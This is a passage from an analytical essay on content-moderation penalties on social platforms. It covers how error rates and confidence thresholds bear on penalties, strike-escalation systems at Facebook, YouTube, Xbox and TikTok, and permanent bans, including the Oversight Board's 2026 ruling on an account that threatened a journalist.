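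The formula also predicts that the two kinds of error are equally damaging, but more students stole when honest people risked a fine than when thieves might escape. The gap was small and only marginally significant in the first experiment, and 17 percentage points in the second. Rizzolli and Stanca's explanation is that people who dislike risk value the first €10 more than the second. When honest students risked a fine, they might go home with nothing, while a thief was sure of €10. When thieves might escape, an honest student was sure of €10, and a thief got either €10 or €20.

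To check this explanation, the researchers changed the starting sums. They gave €20 to students who risked a wrongful fine and nothing to students in the version where thieves might escape. The pattern reversed, with 77.8% stealing in the first group and 94.4% in the second. Once the stakes matched, the kind of error students faced made no significant difference, so there was no sign that people stole more because they resented an unjust system.

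These results support the formula's direction more than its exact predictions for a platform. The fine only just cancelled the gain from stealing, so any error made theft profitable, and the error rates were very high. With a €30 fine, honesty would still have been worth €15 even if half of honest students had to pay. Unlike platform users, the students also could not leave, and nobody found out who had paid a fine. But the finding about stakes seems relevant, because a trader who depends on one account, unlike a spammer with 500, resembles the student who might go home with nothing.

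### Keeping confidence apart from severity

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied a Facebook system in 2022 that used a single score to choose between hiding and deleting a comment. The score estimated how likely the comment was to have broken the rule on violence and incitement, and a higher score led to a harsher response. It included no separate estimate of how serious the threat was.

A classifier may easily recognise the explicit words in "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending", but a stalker's comment such as "I know which school your daughter goes to" contains none. A system with one score could delete the first comment and only hide the second, or miss the second altogether. The account penalty did depend on a user's recent violations, but that measures repetition rather than severity. Facebook had other ways of catching threats, so the stalker might still have been caught, but this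 part of the system could not treat the stalker's comment as worse.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe hiding as a way to make borderline comments less visible without removing them, since readers could still choose to show all comments. "Borderline" can mean that a comment is a mild violation or that it is unclear whether it is one. To tell these apart, a moderator needs to estimate both how serious the violation would be and how likely it is that the comment breaks the rules.

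| | Minor, if it is a violation | Grave, if it is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | An advert for cheap sunglasses: delete it and warn the user | A stranger's home address with a call to attack them: delete it and suspend or ban the user |
| Doubtful | A possible insult between friends: leave it up | "You're dead on Saturday": hide it and have a person read it |

### How confident is confident enough

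A moderator that has both estimates still needs a rule for combining them. Let *B* be the benefit of a penalty if the user is guilty, after subtracting the burden on that user, and let *C* be the cost if the user is innocent. With confidence *c*, the expected benefit is *c* × *B* and the expected cost is (1 − *c*) × *C*. The penalty is better than doing nothing if the first is larger, which happens when

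*c* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the harm of a wrongful suspension equals the benefit of a correct one, suspension is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 0.5. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Take a sincere threat, with these invented values:

| | *B* | *C* | Better than nothing above | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | From 0.20 to about 0.66 |
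| Suspension | 4 | 6 | 0.60 | From about 0.66 to 0.93 |
| Permanent ban | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | Above about 0.93 |

The last two columns differ because a penalty must be better than the next milder option as well as better than doing nothing. At a confidence of 0.62, a suspension has an expected value of 0.62 × 4 − 0.38 × 6, or 0.2, but a warning has an expected value of 0.525. The same formula, applied to the differences between two penalties, gives the confidence above which the harsher one is better. Moving from a warning to a suspension adds 3 units of benefit and 5.75 of harm, so a suspension is better above 5.75 / (3 + 5.75), or about 0.66. Moving from a suspension to a ban adds 6 units of benefit and 84 of harm, so a ban is better above 84 / (6 + 84), or about 0.93.

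The values assigned to a penalty's benefit and harm have to change with the violation. Banning someone for one sunglasses advert might do only 0.5 units of good, but 90 units of harm if the user is innocent. The threshold for a ban would then be above 0.99, so a moderator with 99% confidence still should not ban. A platform that uses the same thresholds for every rule is again treating confidence as a measure of severity.

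Very grave violations cause the opposite problem. If suspending a guilty user prevents 40 units of harm instead of 4, the threshold falls to 6/46, or 13%. The platform would then suspend people who were probably innocent because the accusation was so serious, whereas criminal courts do not accept weaker proof for worse crimes. A higher *C* partly corrects this, since a false accusation of child exploitation damages a person far more than a false accusation of spam. If *C* rises to 60, the threshold returns to 60%. The platform can also act on the post without suspending the user. Hiding a possible threat for an hour does little harm to an innocent user and may provide most of the urgent protection, so weak evidence can justify it. Suspending the user requires much stronger evidence.

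Asking a person to check first is often better than any immediate penalty. At a confidence of 0.8, the best automatic choice is a suspension, worth 2 units. If a reviewer could always tell who was guilty, the platform would ban the guilty and leave everyone else alone, which is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 units. The review is therefore worth up to 6 units, minus the reviewer's time and any harm done during the wait. At 0.99, an immediate ban is worth 9 units and a perfect review 9.9, so the review adds at most 0.9 units. At Meta, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but by then the user has already lost the account.

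All these thresholds assume that the scores are calibrated, so that 95% of comments scoring 0.95 are violations. A bug can break that assumption without changing the scores. If the false positives at that score double, there are two permissible comments for every 19 violations. Only about 90% of the comments are then violations, which is no longer enough to justify an automatic ban. A platform that uses such thresholds therefore needs to keep checking samples by hand and to stop automatic bans when the error rate jumps.

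### Should doubt reduce the penalty?

Many people would reject this whole approach because it conflicts with how criminal courts treat doubt. In principle, a court that is only 70% sure of someone's guilt acquits, rather than imposing 70% of the sentence. If it convicts, it sets the sentence by the seriousness of the crime. Under the thresholds above, the same threat can lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban depending on how sure the moderator is.

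The objection has merit. A platform that warns everyone at 0.5 treats every user wrongly, because a warning is too mild for those who made a sincere threat and the others deserve no penalty. The approach also violates parity, as the deterrence formula does.

A defender of the thresholds can point to the totals. Among 100 users at a confidence of 0.5, warning everyone produces 50 units of benefit and 12.5 of harm, while suspending everyone produces 200 of benefit and 300 of harm. The warnings are all slightly wrong, but no other automatic choice does better. This defense is fair if penalties are judged by their results, but it will not satisfy the innocent half, who have each received an accusation that the platform gave only a 50% chance of being true.

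A better reply is that some of these measures needn't be penalties. Airport staff who open a suitcase aren't accusing its owner. They impose a small burden because of a risk, and they stop once they have looked inside. Similarly, a platform can hide a possible threat while someone checks it, then restore it with no mark on the account or impose the full penalty for a threat. Goldman's advice to use milder remedies in doubtful cases is easier to defend in this form, because doubt affects only the precaution.

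Whether a measure is a precaution or a penalty depends on how it works. Facebook's 2022 warning was a mild penalty, because it came with a deletion for breaking the rules, and users with a recent violation got a suspension the next time. A prompt to reread a comment before posting it would not have accused anyone. Hiding a comment doesn't either, but it is a precaution only if someone eventually checks the comment. Otherwise the author loses most of their readers indefinitely, often without knowing, and has no finding to contest.

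### Errors during the autumn 2026 elections

Meta's suspension of the No Kings account in October 2026 shows that a moderator can be right about the facts and still impose the wrong penalty. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that the Anthropic Claude tool that triggered the suspension was reading at about four times the normal rate. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the requests "resembled automated bot traffic". They probably were automated. But the suspension removed the account's posts, although Meta's suspicion was about what the account was reading. Meta could have addressed that suspicion and left the posts online by slowing the account's requests or asking its administrators to confirm who they were.

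The date also affected how much harm a wrongful suspension would do, because the coalition was promoting nearly 3,000 events that day. With the values above, suspending the account is better than doing nothing when confidence exceeds 0.60. If the timing makes a wrongful suspension ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 60/64, or about 0.94. Meta could reply that the benefit of a correct suspension was also larger, because bursts of activity can mean that someone has hijacked an account, and a hijacker could have sent supporters false information about voting. If the harm and the benefit are both ten times as large, the threshold returns to 0.60. When both are large, the moderator has reason to check quickly and to choose a measure that does little damage if it is wrong.

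The account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m., according to Wallace. About an hour later, a second, automated check by Meta flagged the suspension as a mistake, and the coalition regained full access at 5:33 p.m. If that check used information that was available from the start, running it before the suspension would have prevented the error.

Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram account that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the campaign was posting from a rally at the time, a week before the election. The account was back by early the next morning. The notice said that her account, or activity on it, did not follow the rules on account integrity. It did not describe the suspension as a precaution, if Meta meant it as one.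 It gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal before Meta disabled the account. Nearly six months may be generous for an ordinary user, but the time after the election was of no use to a candidate.

In Brazil, the dispute was mainly about reach and advertising. President Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, before the runoff on 25 October, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat the two equally. Wallace reports that Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Meta denied any bias and blamed global technical faults, anti-fraud measures and legal compliance (Savarese, 2026, *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*). One fault froze the view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries, and another disrupted the creation of advertisements from existing posts for a day. Meta also said that about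 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders (Morales, 2026, *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*).

Most of these events were not penalties. A frozen view counter involves no decision that anyone broke a rule, and a court order is not the platform's own judgment. Automatic anti-fraud limits come closer, because software imposes them on suspicion. Savarese cites a report in the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* on leaked messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that Lula's campaign could not pay to show certain posts to more people. The engineers blamed system failures. Prosecutors were not convinced, because the errors differed between the candidates.

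A candidate whose reach is reduced loses voters' attention whether the cause is a penalty, a precaution or a bug. Meta acknowledged that technical issues had curbed the reach of Lula's content (Ribeiro, 2026, *Meta admits "technical issues" hurt Lula online. His campaign sees bias*). If a platform deliberately reduced a candidate's reach by the same amount while it checked a suspicion, it could not defend this as a mild precaution just because every post stayed up.

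Wallace reports a two-hour human review for the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts, which makes an automatic restriction provisional and limits how long a mistake can last. This review would not have helped No Kings, even if it had covered protest groups and ordinary posts, because that account was visible again after about 90 minutes. When an account matters mainly for a single afternoon, a person has to review the restriction before it takes effect.

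## Heavier penalties for repeated violations

Platforms count a user's violations and impose heavier penalties as the count rises, so a mistaken strike that does little harm at first can do much more later. Someone who ignores a wrongful warning in March may be barred from posting for a month in November because of it. Whether platforms should count violations therefore depends on how many strikes are mistaken, and on why a second violation should carry a heavier penalty than a first.

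### Four ways of counting

Facebook and YouTube publish their current rules. Xbox (2023) announced a system modelled on penalty points for drivers. *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system* (de Bailliencourt, 2023) explains the system TikTok introduced the same year. The Xbox suspension lengths below come from TechRaptor.

| | Facebook | YouTube | Xbox | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
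| What earns a strike | Most removals, depending on severity, context and the post's age | Usually the second violation; the first brings a warning | Every confirmed violation | Every removal for breaking a rule |
| Does severity matter? | Severe strikes have their own threshold for closing the account | Only for severe abuse, which can end a channel at once | Yes, a worse violation adds more strikes | Yes, more harmful violations have a lower threshold |
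| Expiry | One year | 90 days | Six months | 90 days |
| What the count triggers | 1: warning. 2–6: loss of some features, such as posting in groups. 7, 8 and 9: no posting for one, three and seven days. 10 or more: 30 days | 1: no uploads for a week. 2: two weeks. 3: possible permanent removal | 1 or 2: one day. 3: three days. 4: seven. 5: 14. 6: 21. 7: 60. 8: 365 | Permanent ban at the threshold for one feature or one policy, or at a high total |

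Even when strikes are weighted by severity, a minor violation can bring a longer suspension than a serious one. At Xbox, the length of a suspension depends on the player's total strikes, not on the violation that triggers it. TechRaptor lists one strike for profanity and two for sexually inappropriate behaviour. A player who makes three sexual remarks reaches two, four and then six strikes, which lead to suspensions of one, seven and 21 days. If the player then swears, the seventh strike leads to a 60-day suspension, while the same swear word on a clean record would have led to one day. The suspensions cover only social features such as messaging and multiplayer games, so the player can still play alone.

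YouTube has the opposite problem, because any first strike brings the same week without uploads, whether the video broke the rules slightly or seriously. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* presented these uniform penalties, which are easier to predict, in 2019 as part of an effort to help people understand the rules.

TikTok keeps separate counts because repeat violators tend to commit the same kind of violation. De Bailliencourt reports that almost 90% consistently use the same feature and over 75% break the same category of rule. Someone with two strikes for spam and one for an insult is therefore further from a ban than someone with three for insults, unless the overall total is high.

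On Facebook, Meta doesn't give strikes for most violations posted more than 90 days earlier, or for severe violations posted more than four years earlier. It may also count several removals as one strike if it did not notify the user each time. Without these limits, a new classifier run on old posts could take an account from no strikes to ten in an afternoon.

### Facebook's move to the seventh strike

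Before 2023, Facebook was quick to stop people posting for 30 days. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert, then Meta's vice president of content policy, announced that such restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation, after warnings and explanations. The Oversight Board had been pressing Meta for more proportionate penalties. One of Bickert's examples of someone the old system treated badly is a person who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend out to dinner.

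Her main evidence was that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. She took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation.

The figure can't show that, because there is no comparison group. Even if warnings had no effect, a user who broke a rule at random about once every nine months would have an 80% chance of going any given 60 days without a violation. People might also stop because an argument ended or an election passed. And Meta can count only the violations it detects, so some of the 80% may have broken a rule again without being caught.

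Bickert also does not report what penalties these users had received. If they had received only warnings, the 80% figure would set a limit on what harsher treatment could achieve. Blocking 100 of them for 30 days each would take away 3,000 days of posting and could stop at most about 20 people from reoffending within the two months. But if many of them had received the old 30-day blocks, those blocks may be part of the reason 80% did not reoffend. The figure also doesn't justify choosing the seventh strike over the fourth or the tenth.

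Meta could have tested its reform by randomly giving some users the old block and others a warning. The better evidence for the reform comes from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that Facebook users who got a 24-hour suspension improved about as much as those who got only a warning, though the two groups were not strictly comparable.

Bickert also argued that long blocks had sometimes let bad actors stay on Facebook longer, which is plausible. A determined violator who is blocked for 30 days after every strike needs at least half a year to collect six more strikes. Under the new rules, the blocks before the tenth strike total only 11 days, so the same person can reach the heaviest restrictions within a couple of weeks.

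The seventh-strike rule still seems to be in force, but Meta has made it hard to be sure. Meta lists a 30-day block at ten strikes, but according to its *Disabling accounts*, users may face 30-day blocks or lose their accounts after five. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) pointed out this contradiction. It also noted that these posting blocks apply only to Facebook, although Meta counts strikes on Instagram too.

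### What a second violation proves

A common defence of escalation is that someone who breaks a rule again after a warning is defying the rule, and so is more to blame. This is a good reason when the person received the warning, understood it and then did the same kind of thing. A strike for nudity followed by one for spam shows no defiance of the rule on spam. YouTube partly recognises this by letting a warning expire after 90 days if the user completes a short training course and doesn't break the same policy in the meantime.

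Many users, however, seem not to know what they did wrong. Meta lets people erase a first strike for a non-severe violation by completing a similar exercise, and asks them what happened. In early 2025, nearly 50% of the Facebook users who answered said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*. People have an obvious motive to give these answers, but a system that treats every second strike as defiance will still often be wrong.

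Repetition is better evidence that a user is likely to offend again. Suppose 100 users have one strike each. Ninety are occasional violators with a 10% chance of another strike in the coming year, and ten are persistent violators with an 80% chance. About 17 users will get a second strike, and eight of them (47%) will be persistent violators. About seven will get a third, and 88% of those will be persistent violators. The first few strikes therefore greatly improve a platform's predictions. Morris would let the platform use those predictions within the limits of desert, but von Hirsch would not let it use them at all.

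Another, simpler reason to escalate is that the last penalty evidently didn't stop the person from reoffending, though this doesn't show that a longer one would. On Roblox, extending a suspension from an hour to a day stopped only 18 in every 1,000 frequent violators from reoffending.

Sometimes the penalty was the wrong kind. The Oversight Board examined an Instagram account that Meta had restricted ten times, seven of them for 30 days, before closing it over threats against a journalist. Each restriction stopped the owner from broadcasting live, but his threats were images in ordinary posts, which he could still publish. Seven months without live video therefore gave Meta almost no evidence of how he would have responded to a week without posting. The Board doubted that losing live video has much effect on people who break the rules in other ways, and it suggested making such accounts read-only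 for a set period.

### Paying twice for the same act

Desert theorists have a more basic objection. Suppose a user serves a seven-day suspension for an insult in January and gets 14 days for an equally nasty one in March. The extra seven days cannot be for the January insult, because the user has already been punished for it. They must be for the March insult, and if the harm was the same, only greater blame could justify them. Some theorists conclude that a criminal record should make no difference to a sentence.

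Von Hirsch takes a middle position, which penal theorists call the progressive loss of mitigation. A first offender deserves some leniency, because decent people lapse and can respond to criticism. That leniency shrinks with each repeat offense, and the penalty stops rising when none is left. On this view, the last penalty in a strike system should be what the violation deserves on its own, and the earlier ones should be more lenient. Facebook's blocks at least level off at 30 days. Xbox's suspensions reach a year, and few people would say a single swear word deserves that.

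Economists find rising penalties hard to justify for a different reason. A second fake giveaway does as much harm as the first, so in Polinsky and Shavell's model it should carry the same penalty, *h* / *p*. A heavier penalty would deter only people whose gain exceeds the harm, and in the model their violations are worthwhile. Escalation can therefore help only where the usual penalty deters too little, which is often the case in practice because better enforcement costs money.

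Escalation works partly by raising the expected penalty for the first violation. Suppose a platform catches half of all violations and imposes a penalty of 10 units for each one it catches, an average of 5 per violation. If being caught once raises the next penalty to 20, the average for the next violation rises from 5 to 10. A user who expects to offend twice has a 50% chance of being caught the first time, and so should add half of that 5-unit increase to the expected penalty for the first violation, which rises from 5 to 7.5. Escalation doesn't change the expected penalty for a user who doesn't expect to offend again.

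But if a penalty of 10 units deters too few people, it could be set at 20 every time. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a defender of escalation has to show that a mild penalty followed by a heavy one works better than two heavy ones. They had argued in 1998 that it can. In 2003, Winand Emons raised the possibility that the second penalty should sometimes be lower. Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld, in a 1991 paper, were among those who argued separately that an offender's record can reveal someone whom ordinary penalties don't deter enough. This is the same reasoning as for persistent violators, and it justifies a heavier penalty only for people who differ from the rest in this way.

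Moderation errors may give platforms their best argument for penalizing repeat violations more heavily. If one strike in ten is wrong and errors are independent, a user with two strikes has a 1% chance of being innocent both times. A mild first penalty therefore keeps most wrongful penalties mild.

### The pyramid and the commons

Regulators have long worked in a similar way. The criminologist John Braithwaite developed the enforcement pyramid from his work on business regulation, and set it out most fully with Ian Ayres in their 1992 book on responsive regulation. An inspector who finds a dangerous machine starts at the base of the pyramid by talking to the owner. If that fails, the inspector moves up to a warning letter, then a fine, a prosecution and finally the loss of the firm's licence. Most cases should end near the base, and they do so partly because the owner knows that harsher penalties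 can follow. An inspector who could only talk or close the factory would have less influence, since no one would believe that a loose guard rail would lead to closure.

Instagram's penalties have roughly this gap. The Oversight Board described a "significant gulf in severity" between losing access to live video and losing the account, and asked for more steps between them.

In the pyramid, the inspector moves up or down according to how the owner responds, so a firm that repairs its machine returns to the base, whereas a strike count falls only with time. If one user deletes an insult and apologises while another reposts one an hour later under a new photo, Braithwaite's approach would treat them differently at once. Software that reads the whole exchange could do the same if the platform counts the response as well as the violation.

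In her 1990 book on common resources, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed for generations, some for centuries. Those that lasted usually had graduated sanctions: people who broke the rules got small penalties at first, and larger ones depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. She thought a small fine was often enough because most users were willing to obey as long as others did. The fine reminded the offender of the rule and assured everyone else that someone was watching. A heavy fine on a farmer who had taken water in an emergency might only have made him resentful.

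A large platform provides little of that assurance. Facebook sends its warnings privately, so other users don't learn that someone was watching. In the communities Ostrom studied, the monitors were also usually the users themselves or people answerable to them. Her findings support mild first penalties in communities with shared rules, a description that fits a Discord server or a small forum much better than Facebook.

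Moderation professionals tend to favour the same approach. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 of them in June and July 2022, and the proposals included responsive regulation. Participants wanted platforms to educate users before penalising them, except in cases of grave harm or malicious intent. A research manager at Meta suggested giving first-time violators perhaps 24 hours to undo the violation before a strike applied. Matthew Katsaros, who had worked at Twitter and Facebook, said his analyses on several platforms had found very few repeat offenders.

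Other participants described limits to patience with repeated violations. A data scientist at Twitter said that a scammer who has three days to operate may well find the scam worthwhile. Amber Grandprey-Shores, a moderator on Twitch and Discord, said she could not put one person's good intentions ahead of the other 999 people in a chat. A Meta researcher warned that eating disorders, self-injury and radicalisation can get steadily worse, so the same number of violations may mean different things for different rules.

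The participants had a combined 230 years of experience in the field, but their views are not test results. They were mostly Western and highly educated, and Blackwell approached industry staff through people she already knew. Katsaros's observation has the same weakness as Bickert's 80% figure, because people who never offend again might have stopped without any education.

### How mistaken strikes add up

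Suppose every innocent post has a 0.1% chance of earning a false strike, and a user who breaks no rules writes 3,000 posts and comments a year, or about eight a day. The user should expect three false strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* strikes when the average is *m* is very close to

*e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

With *m* = 3, this person has about a 3.4% chance of getting at least seven strikes, the number at which Facebook stops them from posting.

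| Posts a year | Expected false strikes | Chance of seven or more | Threshold that keeps the risk below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | Almost zero | 3 strikes |
| 3,000 | 3 | 3.4% | 9 strikes |
| 10,000 | 10 | 87% | 20 strikes |

The 0.1% rate is probably too high for an average Facebook post, since Meta says it wrongly removes less than that and not every removal leads to a strike. The result is very sensitive to this rate. At 0.03%, the user with 3,000 posts has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching seven false strikes, while at 0.2% the chance is 39%. Errors are also not independent. A person who keeps joking in the same way, or keeps quoting the abuse they receive, will keep triggering the same mistake. With a 1% error rate, 700 posts a year are enough for a 55% chance of seven false strikes. When the same mistake recurs, the second strike adds almost nothing to the evidence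 from the first.

Mistaken strikes are much less likely to add up if they expire sooner. If Facebook's strikes lasted 90 days instead of a year, the chance that the user with 3,000 posts had seven mistaken strikes at any given moment would fall to about 1 in 80,000. But a short expiry period helps little if the threshold is also low. With the same posts and error rate, the chance of having reached YouTube's limit of three strikes in 90 days is 3.9% at any given moment. A year contains four such periods, so the risk over the year is around 15% or more. Most people upload far fewer than 3,000 videos, although YouTube's rules also cover comments.

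The expiry of strikes also helps people who space out their violations. Someone who gets a YouTube strike every 46 days never has three within 90 days, so they can continue indefinitely at about eight strikes a year. If the platform detects only one violation in five, they commit about 40 violations a year. Making strikes for grave violations last longer than strikes for minor ones would solve much of this problem.

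Removing a single strike greatly reduces an innocent user's chance of being blocked from posting. Users can remove their first false strike by completing Meta's exercise, though it teaches them about a rule they didn't break. It then takes eight false strikes to reach the block, and the chance of that falls from 3.4% to 1.2%.

The table also suggests that a fair threshold should rise with the number of posts, as the EU's Article 23 implies by requiring platforms to consider the share of illegal posts as well as their number. The threshold should rise more slowly than the number of posts, because random variation is proportionally smaller in large numbers. Going from 300 posts to 3,000 multiplies the expected false strikes by ten but the safe threshold only by three, so a fixed percentage would be far too generous to busy accounts. Adjusting for volume makes sense as a way to allow for strikes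 that are likely to be mistakes. It therefore suits mainly minor violations, where a mistake is a realistic explanation, and not threats, which harm their target just as much when the sender has also posted thousands of harmless photos.

Before a serious penalty, it is better to review the flagged posts. Suppose 100,000 innocent users each make 3,000 posts in a year. Checking all their false strikes would mean reviewing 300,000 posts. About 3,350 of these users would reach seven strikes in the year, so checking only at that point would mean reviewing about 23,500 posts, plus those of the guilty users who also reached seven. Reversing one strike is enough to bring a user back below seven. If reviewers' errors were independent, even reviewers who wrongly upheld half of all false strikes would uphold all seven for fewer than 1% of these 3,350 users, or about 26 people.

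They would work less well for the person who keeps making the same joke, because a reviewer who misreads it once may misread it seven times. Someone who sees all seven posts together, with the friends' replies, is much more likely to get the joke. The review therefore has to reopen the six earlier strikes, because otherwise those unchecked decisions will still determine most of the penalty.

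## Permanent bans

Most strike systems can end in a permanent ban, and a few types of violation lead to one immediately. Bans are common. Grimm's *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* counts more than 10 million account closures a month in the EU's public database of moderation decisions in the second half of 2025, alongside more than 20 million suspensions. Meta accounted for the vast majority of both. Many of the closed accounts were probably fake or sent spam, but the totals don't separate them from accounts that people had used for years.

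### What a ban prevents and what it costs

Unlike a suspension, a permanent ban gives the user no chance to return and behave better. It may deter other people, but it affects the banned user mainly through incapacitation. It stops both users who would never have changed and users who would have stopped breaking the rules the next day, and the platform can't find out afterwards which kind a banned user was.

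Suppose a user with a grudge would harass people eight times in the coming year, with the number halving every year after that, for a total of 16. If the grudge fades just as quickly while the user is suspended, a one-year suspension prevents eight of these violations and a three-year suspension prevents 14. A permanent ban prevents only two more, and the user never gets the account back. The ban is hard to justify if those two violations would be insults, but a platform could reasonably choose it if either might be an attempt to lure a child.

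How much a ban harms a user depends on what they had built on the platform. In September 2026 Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, without warning and without telling her which rule her Facebook account had broken. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, she lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile, an Instagram account from 2011, and another devoted to her dog, and compared the loss to a house fire.

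A permanent ban does little to stop someone with almost nothing to lose, such as a spammer who can replace a day-old account with a new one. It does the most harm to people who have the most to lose, and it fully excludes anyone who obeys it, even if the ban was a mistake.

With the invented values used earlier, a wrongful ban does 90 units of harm and a correct one does 10 units of good, so a ban is better than doing nothing when confidence exceeds 90%. If a wrongful ban does only 9 units of harm on a day-old account, the threshold falls to 9/19, or 47%. If it does 900 units on a 20-year-old account, the threshold rises to 99%. Few people would accept the 47% threshold, because it allows bans on newcomers who are more likely innocent than guilty. Account age is better used to decide how carefully a platform should check before a ban than to set the threshold.

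In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, a group of trust-and-safety practitioners, similarly propose that a person review every permanent ban on an established account run by a human. Platforms could still close accounts in bulk when a script opens hundreds of them a second. Skeadas and colleagues would consider temporarily restricting an account during the review, depending on the risks to everyone involved.

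Meta's Cross-Check programme already gives some accounts extra human review, but it selects them for their prominence. In October 2026 the Oversight Board asked why the programme had not covered the No Kings account, according to Prokerala's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). Adding more political accounts would be sensible but would not have helped Ault, whose profile mattered mainly to her.

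### When one act is enough

According to its policies and its explanations of them to the Oversight Board, Meta can close an account after a single violation involving child sexual exploitation, a genuine risk of physical harm, high-risk drugs or human exploitation. Such a rule is easiest to defend when the act itself proves serious blame and serious danger, because waiting for a second violation would add little evidence and could lead to another person being harmed.

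A permanent ban is proportionate for someone who knowingly shares a video of child sexual abuse. Sharing it harms the child again, and nobody needs a warning to know that it is wrong. Giving this user another chance would put other children at risk.

But an automated moderator's finding of "child sexual exploitation" is much weaker evidence than a confirmed video. Many people told the Oversight Board that Meta had banned them for such material although they had never posted anything like it. Their claims are unverified, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) also reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. Grimm cites a 2022 incident in which Google's software wrongly flagged a father's photo of his naked child.

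The category is also broad. Meta does not ban an account for every breach of its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. The Instagram account in the Board's June decision had broken that policy during the previous year and was not banned for it. A platform should block the suspected material and lock the account at once, as a precaution, but ban the account only after a person has confirmed what the image shows.

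Before permanently banning an account, a platform also has to establish who posted the material. Suppose a hacker takes over a grandmother's account and uses it to share an abuse video. The account is dangerous while the hacker controls it, which justifies locking it immediately. But the grandmother did nothing wrong, and the danger ends once she regains control. A permanent ban would take away her photographs and contacts, while the hacker would lose only a stolen account and could steal another. Some people who wrote to the Board said Meta had banned them after strangers took over their accounts.

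A guilty user can claim to have been hacked, so the platform should look for evidence before accepting the claim. A login from an unfamiliar device, followed by a new email address and a sudden change of language, would support it. If the evidence remains unclear, the platform can keep the account locked without declaring its owner guilty.

A death threat is harder to judge because it may be a political slogan or banter, like the footballer's comment. The Board's first decision on a permanent ban concerned a much clearer threat.

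### The journalist under the bullseye

In 2025 Meta permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, then asked the Oversight Board to review the decision. It submitted five posts published between December 2024 and July 2025. Two showed a female journalist's face under a bullseye. The third called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. The fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, and called for their deportation because of their religion.

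Meta did not act on the bullseyes until the journalist complained to employees she knew. Their first intervention led Meta to remove the "whore" post and add a strike. Reviewers found the threats only after a second complaint. Meta then closed the account and others linked to the same man, two of which had also targeted her. The account did not quite have enough strikes to be closed automatically, so Meta based the closure mainly on the threats.

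In June 2026 the Oversight Board upheld the ban. It found the threats credible, and the journalist's evidence supported this finding. She said the man had a history of violence, had stalked her offline and had prompted a barrage of threats from his followers. She had taken security measures that restricted her work and private life. The Board saw no sign that the bullseyes were figurative. One post also compared politicians to autocrats, but the threat was unrelated to that opinion, and the other post contained only the threat.

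The Board counted the man's large audience against him because he was not a public figure whom people had a special interest in hearing, and more followers meant a greater chance that one of them would act on the threat. It treated his many earlier strikes as further, but not decisive, support for the ban. It concluded that closing the account was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist.

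The Board was right to want him off Instagram, but its claim that nothing milder would have worked is less convincing. In the same decision, it criticised Meta for having no penalty between ordinary strikes and a permanent ban for violations this serious, but the lack of such a penalty does not make a ban necessary. The Board suggested long fixed-term suspensions, like those Meta has used for public leaders during civil unrest, for cases with mitigating factors. A fixed term would have been risky here because it could expire while the man was still dangerous. But a suspension that lasted until a review found the danger had passed could have protected the journalist equally well, while giving the man a chance to return.

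The ban also left him able to post on platforms outside Meta, where the Board found he was still active, though with a much smaller audience. If the main danger was that he would attack the journalist himself, closing his Instagram account did little to stop him. It helped mainly by cutting him off from 70,000 people who might have joined in.

Much of the Board's criticism was about Meta's failure to act earlier. Someone without friends at the company would have had no way to get the threats reviewed. The delay was also unfair to the account holder, because Meta dealt with several of his violations together during the final review, when it was too late for him to change his behaviour.

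The earlier penalties gave him little reason to, because Meta restricts live broadcasts on Instagram instead of suspending accounts. Live video requires at least 1,000 followers, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. So someone with 200 followers loses nothing from the restriction and may feel no real penalty before the ban.

The published rules are confusing too. Meta gives both five strikes and ten as the threshold for a 30-day restriction. It also doesn't clearly distinguish "severe" violations, which count towards a separate strike limit, from "egregious" ones, which can close an account at once. Reviewers identify egregious violations by considering factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Oversight Board thought this so broad that two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same facts. An automated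 moderator with only that instruction would have the same problem, and might apply its own interpretation to millions of accounts.

### What the Board asked for, and what Meta did

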